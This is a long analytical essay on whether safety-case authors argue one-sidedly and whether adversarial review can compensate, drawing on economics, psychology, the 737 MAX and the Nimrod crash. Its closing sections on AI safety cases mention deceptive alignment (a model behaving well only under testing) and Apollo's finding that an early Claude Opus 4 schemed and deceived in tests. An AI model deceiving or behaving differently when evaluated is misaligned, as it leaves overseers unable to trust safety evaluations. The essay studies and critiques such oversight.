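Author D listed only six of the ten hazards because D thought the job was to argue one side and assumed that somebody else would argue the other. If somebody does, a one-sided safety case may do no harm. Similarly, a barrister defending a client leaves out whatever helps the prosecution, but nobody thinks this makes the trial unfair, because the jury also hears from the prosecution.

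SCSC mostly wants authors to be even-handed, but it allows that under the legal model it may be "perfectly acceptable" for a safety case to argue only that the system is safe. A separate "unsafe case" that argues the opposite would then be missing.

Other engineers expect the reviewer to argue against the safety case. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* describes a review as an exchange between a proposer, usually an engineer, who defends the safety case, and an assessor who "scrutinises and attacks the arguments to uncover any vulnerability". It quotes a 2004 British military standard that called for people to challenge the evidence and arguments "in an attempt to refute them" throughout the system's life. Rae wrote on the mailing list that safety cases "increase the need for strong adversarial review", meaning review by someone whose task is to find faults.

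This defence is attractive because it would make the dispute about authors much less important. A reviewer who finds the four missing hazards can send the safety case back without knowing whether the author overlooked them, hid them or convinced themselves that the hazards didn't matter.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

In their 1999 paper *Advocates*, the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why hiring one neutral person to investigate both sides can work badly. An employer often can't see how hard an investigator has looked, so it has to base pay on the decision that follows. Paid this way, one investigator may cost more than two on opposing sides, or may refuse to look at both sides at any price.

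A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a system is running under restrictions. The regulator should lift them if it has good evidence only of safety, shut the system down if it has good evidence only of danger, and leave the restrictions alone if it has neither or both. A search for either kind of evidence costs the searcher £10,000 in effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other search.

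The regulator first tries a single investigator, who gets a bonus if the decision changes anything. A bonus for leaving things alone would reward the investigator for doing nothing. An investigator who searches on only one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. One who searches on both sides earns it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because exactly one search must succeed and two successes cancel out.

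So the second search costs £10,000 and adds only eight percentage points to the chance of a bonus. To make it worthwhile, the bonus has to be £125,000. The investigator will then earn £60,000 on average for £20,000 worth of effort.

Now the regulator hires two advocates instead. One earns a prize if the regulator lifts the restrictions, and the other earns a prize if it shuts the system down. Each wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A prize of about £41,700 makes each search worthwhile. Together the two advocates cost £20,000 on average, and the regulator gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

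If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus will persuade the single investigator to do both. With a 60% success rate, for example, the investigator earns the bonus 60% of the time with one search but only 48% with two, because the second search is more likely to spoil a good result than to rescue a bad one.

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument assumes that the regulator can pay only for decisions. If it could check the evidence and pay £25,000 for every sound finding, whichever side it helped, one neutral investigator would be willing to search on both sides for an average of £20,000. Some safety evidence is easy enough to check, so their argument doesn't prove that advocates are always better.

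A bigger difficulty in applying the argument to safety cases is that it needs a second advocate who earns more if the regulator shuts the system down. The author of a safety case has a prize to win, but the reviewer normally gets the same salary either way. Without a prize for the second advocate in the example, nobody looks for danger. The regulator then lifts the restrictions whenever the first advocate finds evidence of safety, and in 40% of those cases a search for danger would have found enough evidence to keep them in place.

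### Opponents who know the same facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, gives another argument for a contest. In Milgrom's earlier model of the salesman, the customer had to be sceptical and assume the worst about anything the salesman withheld. Milgrom and Roberts showed that if interested parties compete, even a credulous decision maker can reach the right decision.

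In the earlier example, the author ran ten tests and reported only the five passes. A reviewer who believed there were only five tests would be 95% confident that the system was safe. If a rival then revealed the five failures, the reviewer's confidence would drop to 0.6%, even if the reviewer wasn't suspicious of anyone.

This also protects a good system from an unfair attack. Suppose the system passed nine out of ten tests, and the rival mentions only the failure. A credulous reviewer's confidence in the system would fall from 50% to about 17%, but the author would then show the nine passes, which would raise it to about 98%. Whenever the reviewer is about to make a mistake, one of the parties wants to correct it and can.

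That last condition is demanding because, for every possible mistake, somebody must know the relevant facts, be able to prove them and prefer the correct decision. The rival in the example had the test log. A reviewer who has only the safety case can't do what the rival did, however hostile they are.

### Judging other people's arguments

The psychological argument for a contest comes from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), which proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. If so, people should find reasons for their own side easily and not examine them very hard, but be much more demanding about other people's reasons. Confirmation bias would then be a fairly efficient way to divide the work, with each side looking for arguments in its own favour and the other side finding the flaws in them.

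Mercier and Sperber drew on research using Wason's card task, which Besnard had mentioned on the mailing list. Few people solve the task alone, but groups usually do much better when they can discuss it.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the idea in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved some reasoning problems and gave their reasons. They then judged answers and reasons that supposedly came from other participants. One of these was actually their own, and the researchers had misled them about their original answer. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

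This helps the defence against Leveson's claim that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Even a reviewer with the same training and temperament as the author may criticise the argument better because it is someone else's.

But Trouche's participants were judging an argument for an answer they thought was wrong. A reviewer who already expects the system to be safe has no such disagreement with the author. The problems also contained all the information a careful reader needed to find the mistake. Someone who carefully reads author A's safety case can find every mistake in the treatment of six hazards and still learn nothing about the other four.

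### Does the reviewer want to refute the case?

These theories suggest that a contest can make up for one-sided authors. For a real review to do this, the reviewer has to want to refute the safety case, see the evidence that would refute it, have enough skill and time to use that evidence, and be able to refuse approval. Even if each condition held independently in 80% of reviews, all four would hold in only about 41%.

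Leveson doubts that reviewers approach a safety case as opponents, because she thinks they share the authors' bias. When Rae listed the points under discussion on the mailing list, Leveson replied that review was where her concern about the bias arose.

A safety case claims that the system is acceptably safe and then gives reasons, so the natural way to review it is to check whether each reason holds up. This is a sensible way to find a miscalculated failure rate, but it can't reveal that a list of hazards is too short, just as positive tests in Wason's number game can't reveal that a guessed rule is too narrow.

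Ladkin had told the list that he saw no sign of such a bias among the assessors he worked with. But he conceded that when an argument runs to hundreds of pages and the reader doesn't know enough mathematics to understand half of it, believing the conclusion is "close to a matter of faith". Ladkin didn't want to call this confirmation bias, but the risk to passengers on an unsafe train is the same whatever it is called.

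Rae thinks an explicit argument makes hostile review easier. In *Measurement + Control* (2013), an earlier discussion on the same list, he said there were good reasons to believe that spelling out why you think a system is safe helps combat the bias. He added that an outsider with "a somewhat adversarial mindset" is the only real way to tell whether you are managing safety well or merely think you are. He and Leveson agree about the danger but disagree about whether a written safety argument makes it better or worse. Neither cited an experiment that would settle this.

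Instructions might help make reviewers more hostile, as they made the code reviewers studied by Braz and colleagues more alert to vulnerabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly suggests giving AI developers' challengers the explicit goal of finding flaws in the developers' reasoning.

But an instruction gives the reviewer little reason to persist. Every new objection means another letter, another meeting and perhaps a complaint from the developer. If the reviewer misses something, an accident may come years later or never. A conscientious reviewer will keep looking anyway, but then the defence relies on the reviewer's conscience, much as its opponents would like to rely on the author's.

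### What the reviewer gets to see

A safety reviewer starts with the documents the author supplied, whereas lawyers in a trial can call their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. British inspectors have legal powers to visit a site and demand more, but they need some idea of what to ask for. Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer who took part in the 2013 discussion, warned that an issue that isn't in the safety case "falls off the edge of the table".

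Squair thought the problem bad enough that everyone, regulators included, should stop using safety cases. He preferred the reports he had seen from American defence contractors, who wrote that they had eliminated or controlled "all hazards identified in this report" but did not claim that the system was safe. That wording is more honest, but it doesn't help a reviewer find hazards that the contractor failed to identify.

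A good reviewer can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. The review method in *Computer-assisted safety argument review* includes questions as well as objections, partly so the assessor can check whether the document contains everything the proposer must disclose. A computer records what each party has said and accepted, so that nobody can quietly change position later.

If the reviewer asks each of the four authors whether they know of any hazard that isn't on the list, including any they considered and dismissed, D will name the other four hazards. C will name them too and explain why none of them is credible, so the reviewer can judge the explanation. B will have to admit the omission or lie, and lying is much riskier than leaving something out. A will honestly say no, and the reviewer will learn nothing new.

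So cross-examination works best on authors who know of a problem with their case. It does little about the kind of bias Leveson has in mind, where the author never looked in the right place. To catch that bias, the reviewer has to repeat at least part of the search.

### Skill and time

The example of the ten hazards shows how thoroughly the reviewer has to search. The reviewer will tolerate eight hazards of this size, so to refuse the system on the numbers, they must find at least three of the four that the list leaves out. If they have a 50% chance of finding each one, independently, they will find enough only about 31% of the time. Even with an 80% chance for each, they will approve the unsafe system almost one time in five.

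Reviewers can make up for a good deal of missing skill by being suspicious. A shrewd reviewer who found two hazards that should have been on the list would start to wonder what else was missing. If they refuse approval whenever they find two, a 50% chance of finding each omitted hazard is enough to stop the system about 69% of the time.

Many reviewers may be poorly equipped to attack a safety case. Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the Nimrod crash, discussed this in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He endorsed Kelly's complaint that a safety case needs someone who can challenge its assumptions as well as someone who can write it, and that the ability to challenge is too often missing. He also said that audits of safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance.

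Haddon-Cave quoted an old version of this complaint from a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails when they should have been checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He thought that they might lack the skill, or might believe that nobody wanted more than a compliance check.

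Leveson doubts that any regulator can be an expert on every kind of argument. She thinks few people could do the job well, and she doesn't count herself among them. She asks whether regulators simply accept arguments "because they sound good".

Adding more reviewers won't necessarily help. In Leveson's words, "Review will not solve the problem when our analysis methods are inadequate." The air traffic control standard whose analysis appalled her had a very long list of contributors and vetters. If all the reviewers have learned to look only for failed components, they will probably miss the same interactions.

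Her other objection is about staffing. In 2014, she reported that Norway's petroleum safety regulator had about 160 employees. About 100 of them, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, did compliance and audit work for 105 offshore installations. That is roughly one installation per specialist, compared with almost sixty per inspector in the United States.

These ratios are crude, because a small unmanned platform needs much less attention than a large one with hundreds of people on board. They are also twelve years old, so they don't show how many reviewers either country has today. But the difference was large enough to support Leveson's argument that the United States couldn't afford to review safety cases properly. The ratios also count against a more general objection to safety cases, since they suggest that Norway was willing to pay for a serious review.

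In his reply to Leveson's paper, Wilkinson says that confirmation bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on "rigorous challenge" by the regulator, and he complains that she pays too little attention to this. He also thinks that regulators in those countries have had higher status and better salaries than their American counterparts, at least in the past.

Wilkinson spent ten years in the HSE's offshore division, where he helped develop the safety case regime, and was then the principal architect of Australia's offshore safety authority. He is therefore a good source on what the regulators were trying to do, though he was also defending something he had helped to build. He doesn't say in his reply how often a regulator's challenge uncovered a hazard that the company had missed.

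The best evidence he cites is a 2003 literature review by consultants for the HSE, which found "good support" for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. But the review attributed this largely to companies having to examine their own operations systematically, sometimes for the first time. That is a benefit of writing a safety case, and it doesn't show that anyone attacked the case afterwards or that the attack did any good.

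Reviewers also need time. Rae gave the example of Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005. The operator's safety report had been in the system for well over a year by then, and the review still wasn't complete. Rae worried that it had become common for consultants to write these reports and for neither the customer nor an overstretched regulator to review them thoroughly, though he admitted his evidence about the consultants was partly anecdotal.

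According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, offshore safety cases are now between 400 and 800 pages long. At five minutes a page, reading an 800-page case once takes about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks, not counting any time spent repeating calculations or speaking to people who work on the platform.

Engineers still rely on review. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners and found that review, often by the author's peers, was among the most common ways of gaining confidence in a safety case. Practitioners also commonly looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument, and compared the case with a checklist. The interviews don't show how often these methods find a serious omission.

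### The power to refuse

A reviewer who finds a serious flaw must also be able to act on it. Regulators can usually refuse approval, at least on paper, but they can face considerable pressure to give way because the developer may have spent years and a great deal of money on the system by the time the reviewer sees the final document.

Ladkin described how this works with software. The standard IEC 61508 lets a developer reuse old software as "proven in use" if its record is adequately documented and the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. He said most people don't know what counts as adequate, and when they find out, they protest that nobody has that kind of material. Assessors then come under pressure to accept equipment on weaker evidence than they should. Ladkin blamed the standard's vague wording and wanted it to specify the evidence required.

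Hazards Forum complains that regulators have too much power. It claims that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that operators have little incentive to challenge a regulator's interpretation because they alone bear the consequences of getting it wrong. If this is accurate, some regulators are well able to refuse a case. But the inconsistency would weaken the defence, because the outcome of a good contest shouldn't depend so heavily on who reviews the case.

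Even a reviewer who is completely free to refuse a safety case has to decide which objections are serious enough to justify refusal. Ladkin pointed out that critics of safety arguments are almost inevitably right, since the arguments are long and depend on many assumptions. Yet some of the systems described in these arguments turn out to be acceptably safe. A reviewer who refused every flawed safety case would hardly approve anything. The reviewer therefore needs to attack the argument as hard as possible and then judge fairly how far the objections undermine it.

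### Opponent and judge at once

In a trial, an advocate argues for each side, and a separate judge or jury decides between them. In a safety review, the author is the only advocate, and the reviewer is often both the opponent and the judge. This is the most important difference between trials and safety reviews, and because of it I don't think the author can be compared to a barrister unless the review process changes.

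In Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, the second advocate works hard because a decision against the system earns them a reward. A reviewer who also makes the decision can't safely be given that reward, because anyone who earned more by refusing would refuse too often. A flat salary avoids this problem, but it also removes the reward that was supposed to make the opponent search for evidence against the system.

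If Mercier and Sperber are right that people are poor judges of their own arguments, a reviewer who has spent a month building a case against the system is likely to be a poor judge of that case's strength. Spamann's law students soon came to favour the side they had argued. A reviewer who tries to stay neutral avoids that, but probably won't attack as hard.

A review also has a different aim. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* says the two parties should reach mutual acceptance of their positions, whereas opposing barristers never have to agree. Agreement may well mean that the engineers have settled every serious doubt, but it may also mean that two people who will meet again on the next project have found wording they can both accept.

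Defenders of this argument can reasonably reply that a safety reviewer has a much easier job than a prosecutor, provided that the gaps in the case are visible. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, whereas a reviewer can point to a gap and wait for the author to fill it, because the author has to show that the system is safe. Judges in France and Germany also do much of the questioning themselves, so it isn't absurd for a judge to investigate. Even there, though, the parties normally have lawyers who can point out what the judge has missed.

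The jobs can also be split among different parties. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or regulator makes the decision. The third party can then be as hostile as it likes without also having to be fair. SCSC's "unsafe case" would go further by requiring someone to write a full argument against the system.

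It is hard to find a reviewer who has both a motive to attack the safety case and access to the evidence. Passengers and neighbours have the strongest interest in exposing a danger, but they don't have the test log. The developer's engineers have it, but they work for the developer. A competitor has the expertise and a motive to find faults, but no developer will willingly hand over its designs to one.

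### Company employees who check for the regulator

American civil aviation is a hard test of the defence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises private engineers, many of whom work for the manufacturer, to check on its behalf that the design complies with the rules. These designees have the expertise and access that outside reviewers lack, but their employer wants the aircraft approved, so both the bias and advocacy explanations would lead us to expect trouble.

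Ladkin asked the mailing list why these designees didn't suffer from confirmation bias "in spades" if it was such a big problem. Tom Ferrell, an aviation certification consultant, answered that the system has several reviewers who "look over each other's shoulders". Different designees and government specialists examine most of the evidence, and at least one of them is supposed to be free from pressure over costs and deadlines. The reviewers are also supposed to ask many "what if" questions.

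Ferrell said the system breaks down when those pressures reach the reviewers anyway, sometimes through politics, or when reviewers concentrate on the format of the documents and neglect the technical content. He was seeing the second problem more and more often, and he expected both if aviation adopted safety cases.

Neither Ladkin nor Ferrell had measured how biased the designees were. Ladkin's question rested on the assumption that they weren't biased. Aviation's good safety record doesn't prove that, because airliners might be safe for many other reasons. But Ferrell's answer at least made clear what would count as a failure, and such a failure occurred less than five years later.

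### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Several inquiries then examined how the aircraft had passed certification.

By that time, the FAA had delegated much of the work to a unit inside Boeing. The FAA had previously appointed individual designees itself, but Boeing selected the members of this unit, under FAA supervision. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, reported signs of undue pressure on the unit's members. It also found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

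In September 2020, the final report of a US House of Representatives committee described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the designees who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many of those who felt pressured gave in and signed.

The committee also described a simulator test from 2012, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the committee, several designees knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA.

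This is a clear example of counter-evidence not reaching a reviewer, and the company's own designees were among the people who could have passed it on. We can't tell from the outcome whether the designees hid the result, explained it away or thought reporting it was somebody else's job. In the terms used earlier, they could have resembled B, C or D, but not A, because they already had the evidence.

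The failure fits Ferrell's account fairly well. It is also awkward for Leveson, who had pointed out that civil aviation had one of the best safety records of any industry and used prescriptive rules instead of safety cases. Those rules didn't stop Boeing from withholding an unfavourable test result. One failure doesn't outweigh decades of safe flying, but it shows that reviewers can be badly informed under prescriptive rules too.

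The number of reviewers can be misleading when they all depend on the same source of evidence. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a problem. If they work independently and all have the evidence, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. But if they all need a test result from the same colleague to find the problem, and there is a 20% chance that the colleague won't send it, the chance that they all miss the problem rises to about 22%. Adding a fourth reviewer would only reduce that to about 21%.

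## Two cases examined: the Nimrod aircraft and AI developers

The FAA never received the simulator result that should have worried it. The people who were supposed to check the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had its author's reports but didn't read them properly.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about eighteen months old. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which critics of safety cases have cited ever since. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* notes that the problems Leveson identifies, including confirmation bias, are similar to those Haddon-Cave found.

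Haddon-Cave called the making of the Nimrod safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". Complacency is fairly close to the cognitive bias Leveson has in mind, cynicism sounds more like the strategic advocacy author B describes, and incompetence supports neither explanation.

### Who wrote the Nimrod safety case

Three organisations shared the work, according to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the aerospace company, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which looked after the aircraft in service, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in London Review of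 Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

The ministry was paying BAE to look for faults in its own predecessors' work. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three design changes made by Hawker Siddeley and British Aerospace, and BAE is the successor to both. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried very hot air through a bay next to a fuel tank. British Aerospace connected a second system to the duct in about 1979 and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. A serious fault would have embarrassed BAE, although it might also have brought the company a contract to fix it.

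The project team had its own reasons to hope the aircraft would be found safe. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a 3% cut in the ministry's budget between 2000 and 2003, on top of assumed savings of 3% a year. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Nobody there would have welcomed an expensive redesign of an aircraft that was due for replacement. Unlike the customer in Milgrom's model, the Nimrod's customer may have been almost as pleased as the seller to hear that the aircraft was safe.

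The people who flew in the aircraft had the best reason to want a thorough search. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, had helped write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

### Thirty years of flying

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise.

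Ladkin's narrow definition of confirmation bias, which he illustrated with the cycling vicar, describes this rather well.

The flying record was also weaker evidence than it looked. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during in-flight refuelling. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in service for only about 12 years when BAE began work, so most of the 30-year record provided little evidence about this danger. If the equipment and the hot duct together caused one fatal fire every 30 years on average, the fleet would still have about a 67% chance of getting through the first 12 years without one. Even those 12 years may have understated the later risk, because the aircraft were getting older and the RAF had begun to use them much more heavily in the late 1990s.

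The Nimrod fleet's record also included safety problems. Haddon-Cave said in the speech that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s hadn't caused alarm. In November 2004, with four months of work left on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call".

The people working on the Nimrod interpreted evidence to fit what they already believed, which supports part of the bias explanation. But Leveson blames the instruction to show that a system is safe, whereas their confidence came from the aircraft's history. They would probably have been just as careless if the ministry had asked them to find out whether the aircraft was safe.

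Haddon-Cave did think that the form of the argument could make things worse. His list of faults in military safety cases includes "self-fulfilling prophesies", which means arguing that an aircraft or ship is safe without examining why it might not be. In the speech, he gave the same warning about Goal Structuring Notation, the diagrams that Hobbs tested, because they start from the goal they are supposed to prove. But he was drawing on an inquiry into one aircraft and the wider system around it, and he had no comparable set of safety cases that started from a different question.

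### Hazards that BAE left open

The strongest evidence for the advocacy explanation comes from BAE's handover of its work in 2004. BAE had marked 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, since Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE had recommended only that somebody do further work.

At the handover meetings, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. The Review concludes that BAE "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. This finding strongly supports critics who think authors choose what to show.

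Yet BAE's reports did list the open hazards. Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for not reading the reports carefully and QinetiQ for not reading them at all, which would make little sense if the reports had hidden the same facts that BAE withheld in the meetings. So the safety case was one-sided because it missed or badly assessed serious dangers, but BAE concealed the unfinished state of the work mainly in how it presented the document. The customer could have discovered this by reading the reports, as Milgrom's sceptical customer would have done, but nobody checked, so BAE's silence worked.

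BAE's staff knew that the analysis was unfinished and hid this, but that doesn't mean they thought the aircraft was dangerous. Someone who felt sure that the Nimrod was safe could regard the open hazards as untidy paperwork and keep quiet about them to get the job signed off, without imagining that anybody would die.

Such a person would resemble author B in one respect and author A or C in another. They would bet correctly that the analysis was incomplete, but might wrongly bet that an independent team would find no serious fire risk among the open hazards. Their complacency would have made the concealment easier, because hiding an unfinished analysis seems harmless to someone who thinks they know how it would have turned out.

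After the handover, the project team had to decide how serious the remaining hazards were. It rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. The officer who had led the team later told the inquest that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. According to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, an online forum thread, he said they wouldn't have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now. He could have said this after an honest error or if budget pressure had influenced their judgement without their noticing, so we can't tell from his testimony whether the team was more like A or C.

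### QinetiQ's signature

If someone had challenged the safety case, they might have needed to ask only how many hazards were still open. BAE's representatives would then have had to admit the number or lie.

QinetiQ was in a good position to question BAE's work because it met two of the conditions for an effective review: it had the relevant evidence and could have refused to sign. But Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. He called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". The project team had also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes him describing the ministry's monitoring of BAE's work as the "antonym of intelligent".

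A defender of one-sided safety cases can correctly reply that the Nimrod is no evidence that challenges don't work, because nobody challenged its safety case. But the Nimrod is a reason not to assume that a safety case will be challenged merely because an organisation involved is described as independent.

Other findings have more to do with ordinary bad work. BAE planned the task poorly, rushed it, and made errors of fact and analysis throughout. The project team had a relatively junior person manage it without enough supervision. An author with no opinion about the Nimrod and nothing to gain from approval could have failed in the same ways.

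Even so, bias or financial incentives may have caused some of what looks like incompetence. People tend to hurry a task they consider pointless, and anyone who took the aircraft's safety for granted would have seen little point in this one. A contractor also has an incentive to hurry if it gets paid for finishing. We can't tell from the findings how much of the bad work had these causes.

### BAE's reply and the open questions

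The day after the report came out, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) admitted "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures". The company accepted full responsibility for these failings and apologised unreservedly. The apology covers careless work, but the statement doesn't address whether anyone deliberately withheld information from the customer.

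BAE also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", in an email quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is partly fair, because enemy forces cut short work at the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and Haddon-Cave could only rank the possible sources of fuel by likelihood. But he had no doubt that the hot duct had ignited the fuel. Whatever the fuel's source, BAE had left the fire hazard from that duct open and unclassified.

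The ministry also accepted blame. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the Defence Secretary said that Haddon-Cave had identified key areas "where we have failed in our duty". He then said he was certain that the Nimrod remained safe to fly, partly because the head of the air force had personally assured him that it was.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, accuses Haddon-Cave himself of ignoring evidence that contradicted his conclusions. It argues that the project team's leader should have inherited a continuous safety case from his predecessors, and deserves some credit for commissioning one. The site has much less authority than an official inquiry, and its complaint is mostly about who was to blame within the ministry. It doesn't explain away the open hazards or the unread reports.

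The Review gives strong evidence that complacency, deliberate non-disclosure and poor review all contributed. We can't tell from it how much each mattered, because they occurred together and any of several people could have interrupted the sequence of failures. Even if BAE had been frank at the handover, the project team might still have rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and BAE might have had much less to hide if everyone had been less complacent.

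### AI companies as authors and judges

BAE's work on the Nimrod at least needed the ministry's acceptance, whereas a company that writes a safety case for its own AI model often decides for itself whether to accept it.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Several companies have promised to do something similar. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which committed the company to developing an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals (ones their developers didn't intend). The case would identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

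Under the plans, checking was mainly the job of people inside each company. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Anthropic would take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors.

Everyone involved in such a decision stands to gain from release. The company earns money from the model and keeps up with its competitors, and many employees own shares. The oil company waiting to open its platform has a similar incentive, but it needs someone else's approval.

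This makes a simple version of the advocacy explanation less convincing for some of what AI companies write. If the same managers commission the safety case, read it and decide on the release, they have nobody else to conceal hazards from, and they gain nothing by fooling themselves. They may still do so, as author C did, and their staff may learn what the managers want to hear. For an internal document, bias and motivated reasoning are therefore more plausible explanations than strategic omission by the company as a whole, although one team may still hide something from another.

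A published document has a different audience of customers, investors and legislators, and the company may want to persuade all of them. So the public version could be one-sided for strategic reasons even if the private version was frank. A reviewer who saw both could compare them.

Hiring can also influence what the authors believe. People who think nobody should build powerful AI presumably seldom apply to these companies, and some employees who come to think so leave. The staff who write the safety case may all be sincere and careful, but their views are not a random sample of what competent people think.

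### Evidence that a model can't do something

Many safety cases for AI argue that a model is too limited to cause serious harm. To support this, the developer tries to get the model to do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, and reports that the model failed. Careless testing helps this argument, because the model will appear safer if the developer puts less effort into the attempt.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. If the developer makes 20 attempts, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail. If it makes 300, the chance drops to about 5%. A developer that stops after 20 failures can truthfully report that the model never succeeded. Stopping there could reflect either an honest engineer's expectations or an advocate's wishes.

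Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the way AI researchers construct safety arguments. One example attaches evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two. That argument would have to explain why failure to produce such an attack in tests means that nobody could succeed with more time, better tools or a cleverer approach.

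Feakins and colleagues' larger objection is that the AI literature mostly tries to justify a finished model. In their account, developers argue that a system is safe to release because they can't find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design and also tested it. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases for AI to begin before training and to cover the choices that make a model more or less dangerous, including its training data and methods.

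The Nimrod's safety case was written some 30 years after the aircraft entered service, when changing the design would have been slow and expensive. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that it is counterproductive to reverse-engineer a safety case that should have been written when the system was first developed. Training an AI model takes months rather than decades, but a company that starts its safety argument after training has also already spent the money.

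Starting earlier would also give the claim more time to influence the search for evidence, but an author who found a problem would have more opportunity to act on it.

AI adds another reason why an author may never see counter-evidence. Feakins and colleagues base one example on "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. If such a model behaved well only during testing, even a competent and impartial author might find no evidence of the deception. The safety case would then be badly wrong without being one-sided, unless an impartial author would have known to test for it.

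### What outside reviewers found

Outsiders have examined some models and publicly disagreed with the developers. In 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived so often in some tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even within the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic responded that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that later training had largely fixed the problem.

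Someone like author B would have left Apollo's advice out. Anthropic published it, which is some evidence against the idea that AI developers hide whatever they can. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had considered the advice still valid, since admitting to a problem that has been fixed does a developer little harm and may even make it look thorough. Apollo had also tested a version that the public never received, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word that the final version was better.

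Later that year, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic judged the risk that such behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low, but not completely negligible. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk, but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

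That combination gives a developer less reason to improve the argument than a disagreement about the conclusion would. If a reviewer says the risk is acceptable anyway, the developer may feel that repairing a weak step can wait until the next report. The people who assumed the Nimrod was safe treated its open hazards in roughly this way, although METR had at least read the document and said what it thought was wrong.

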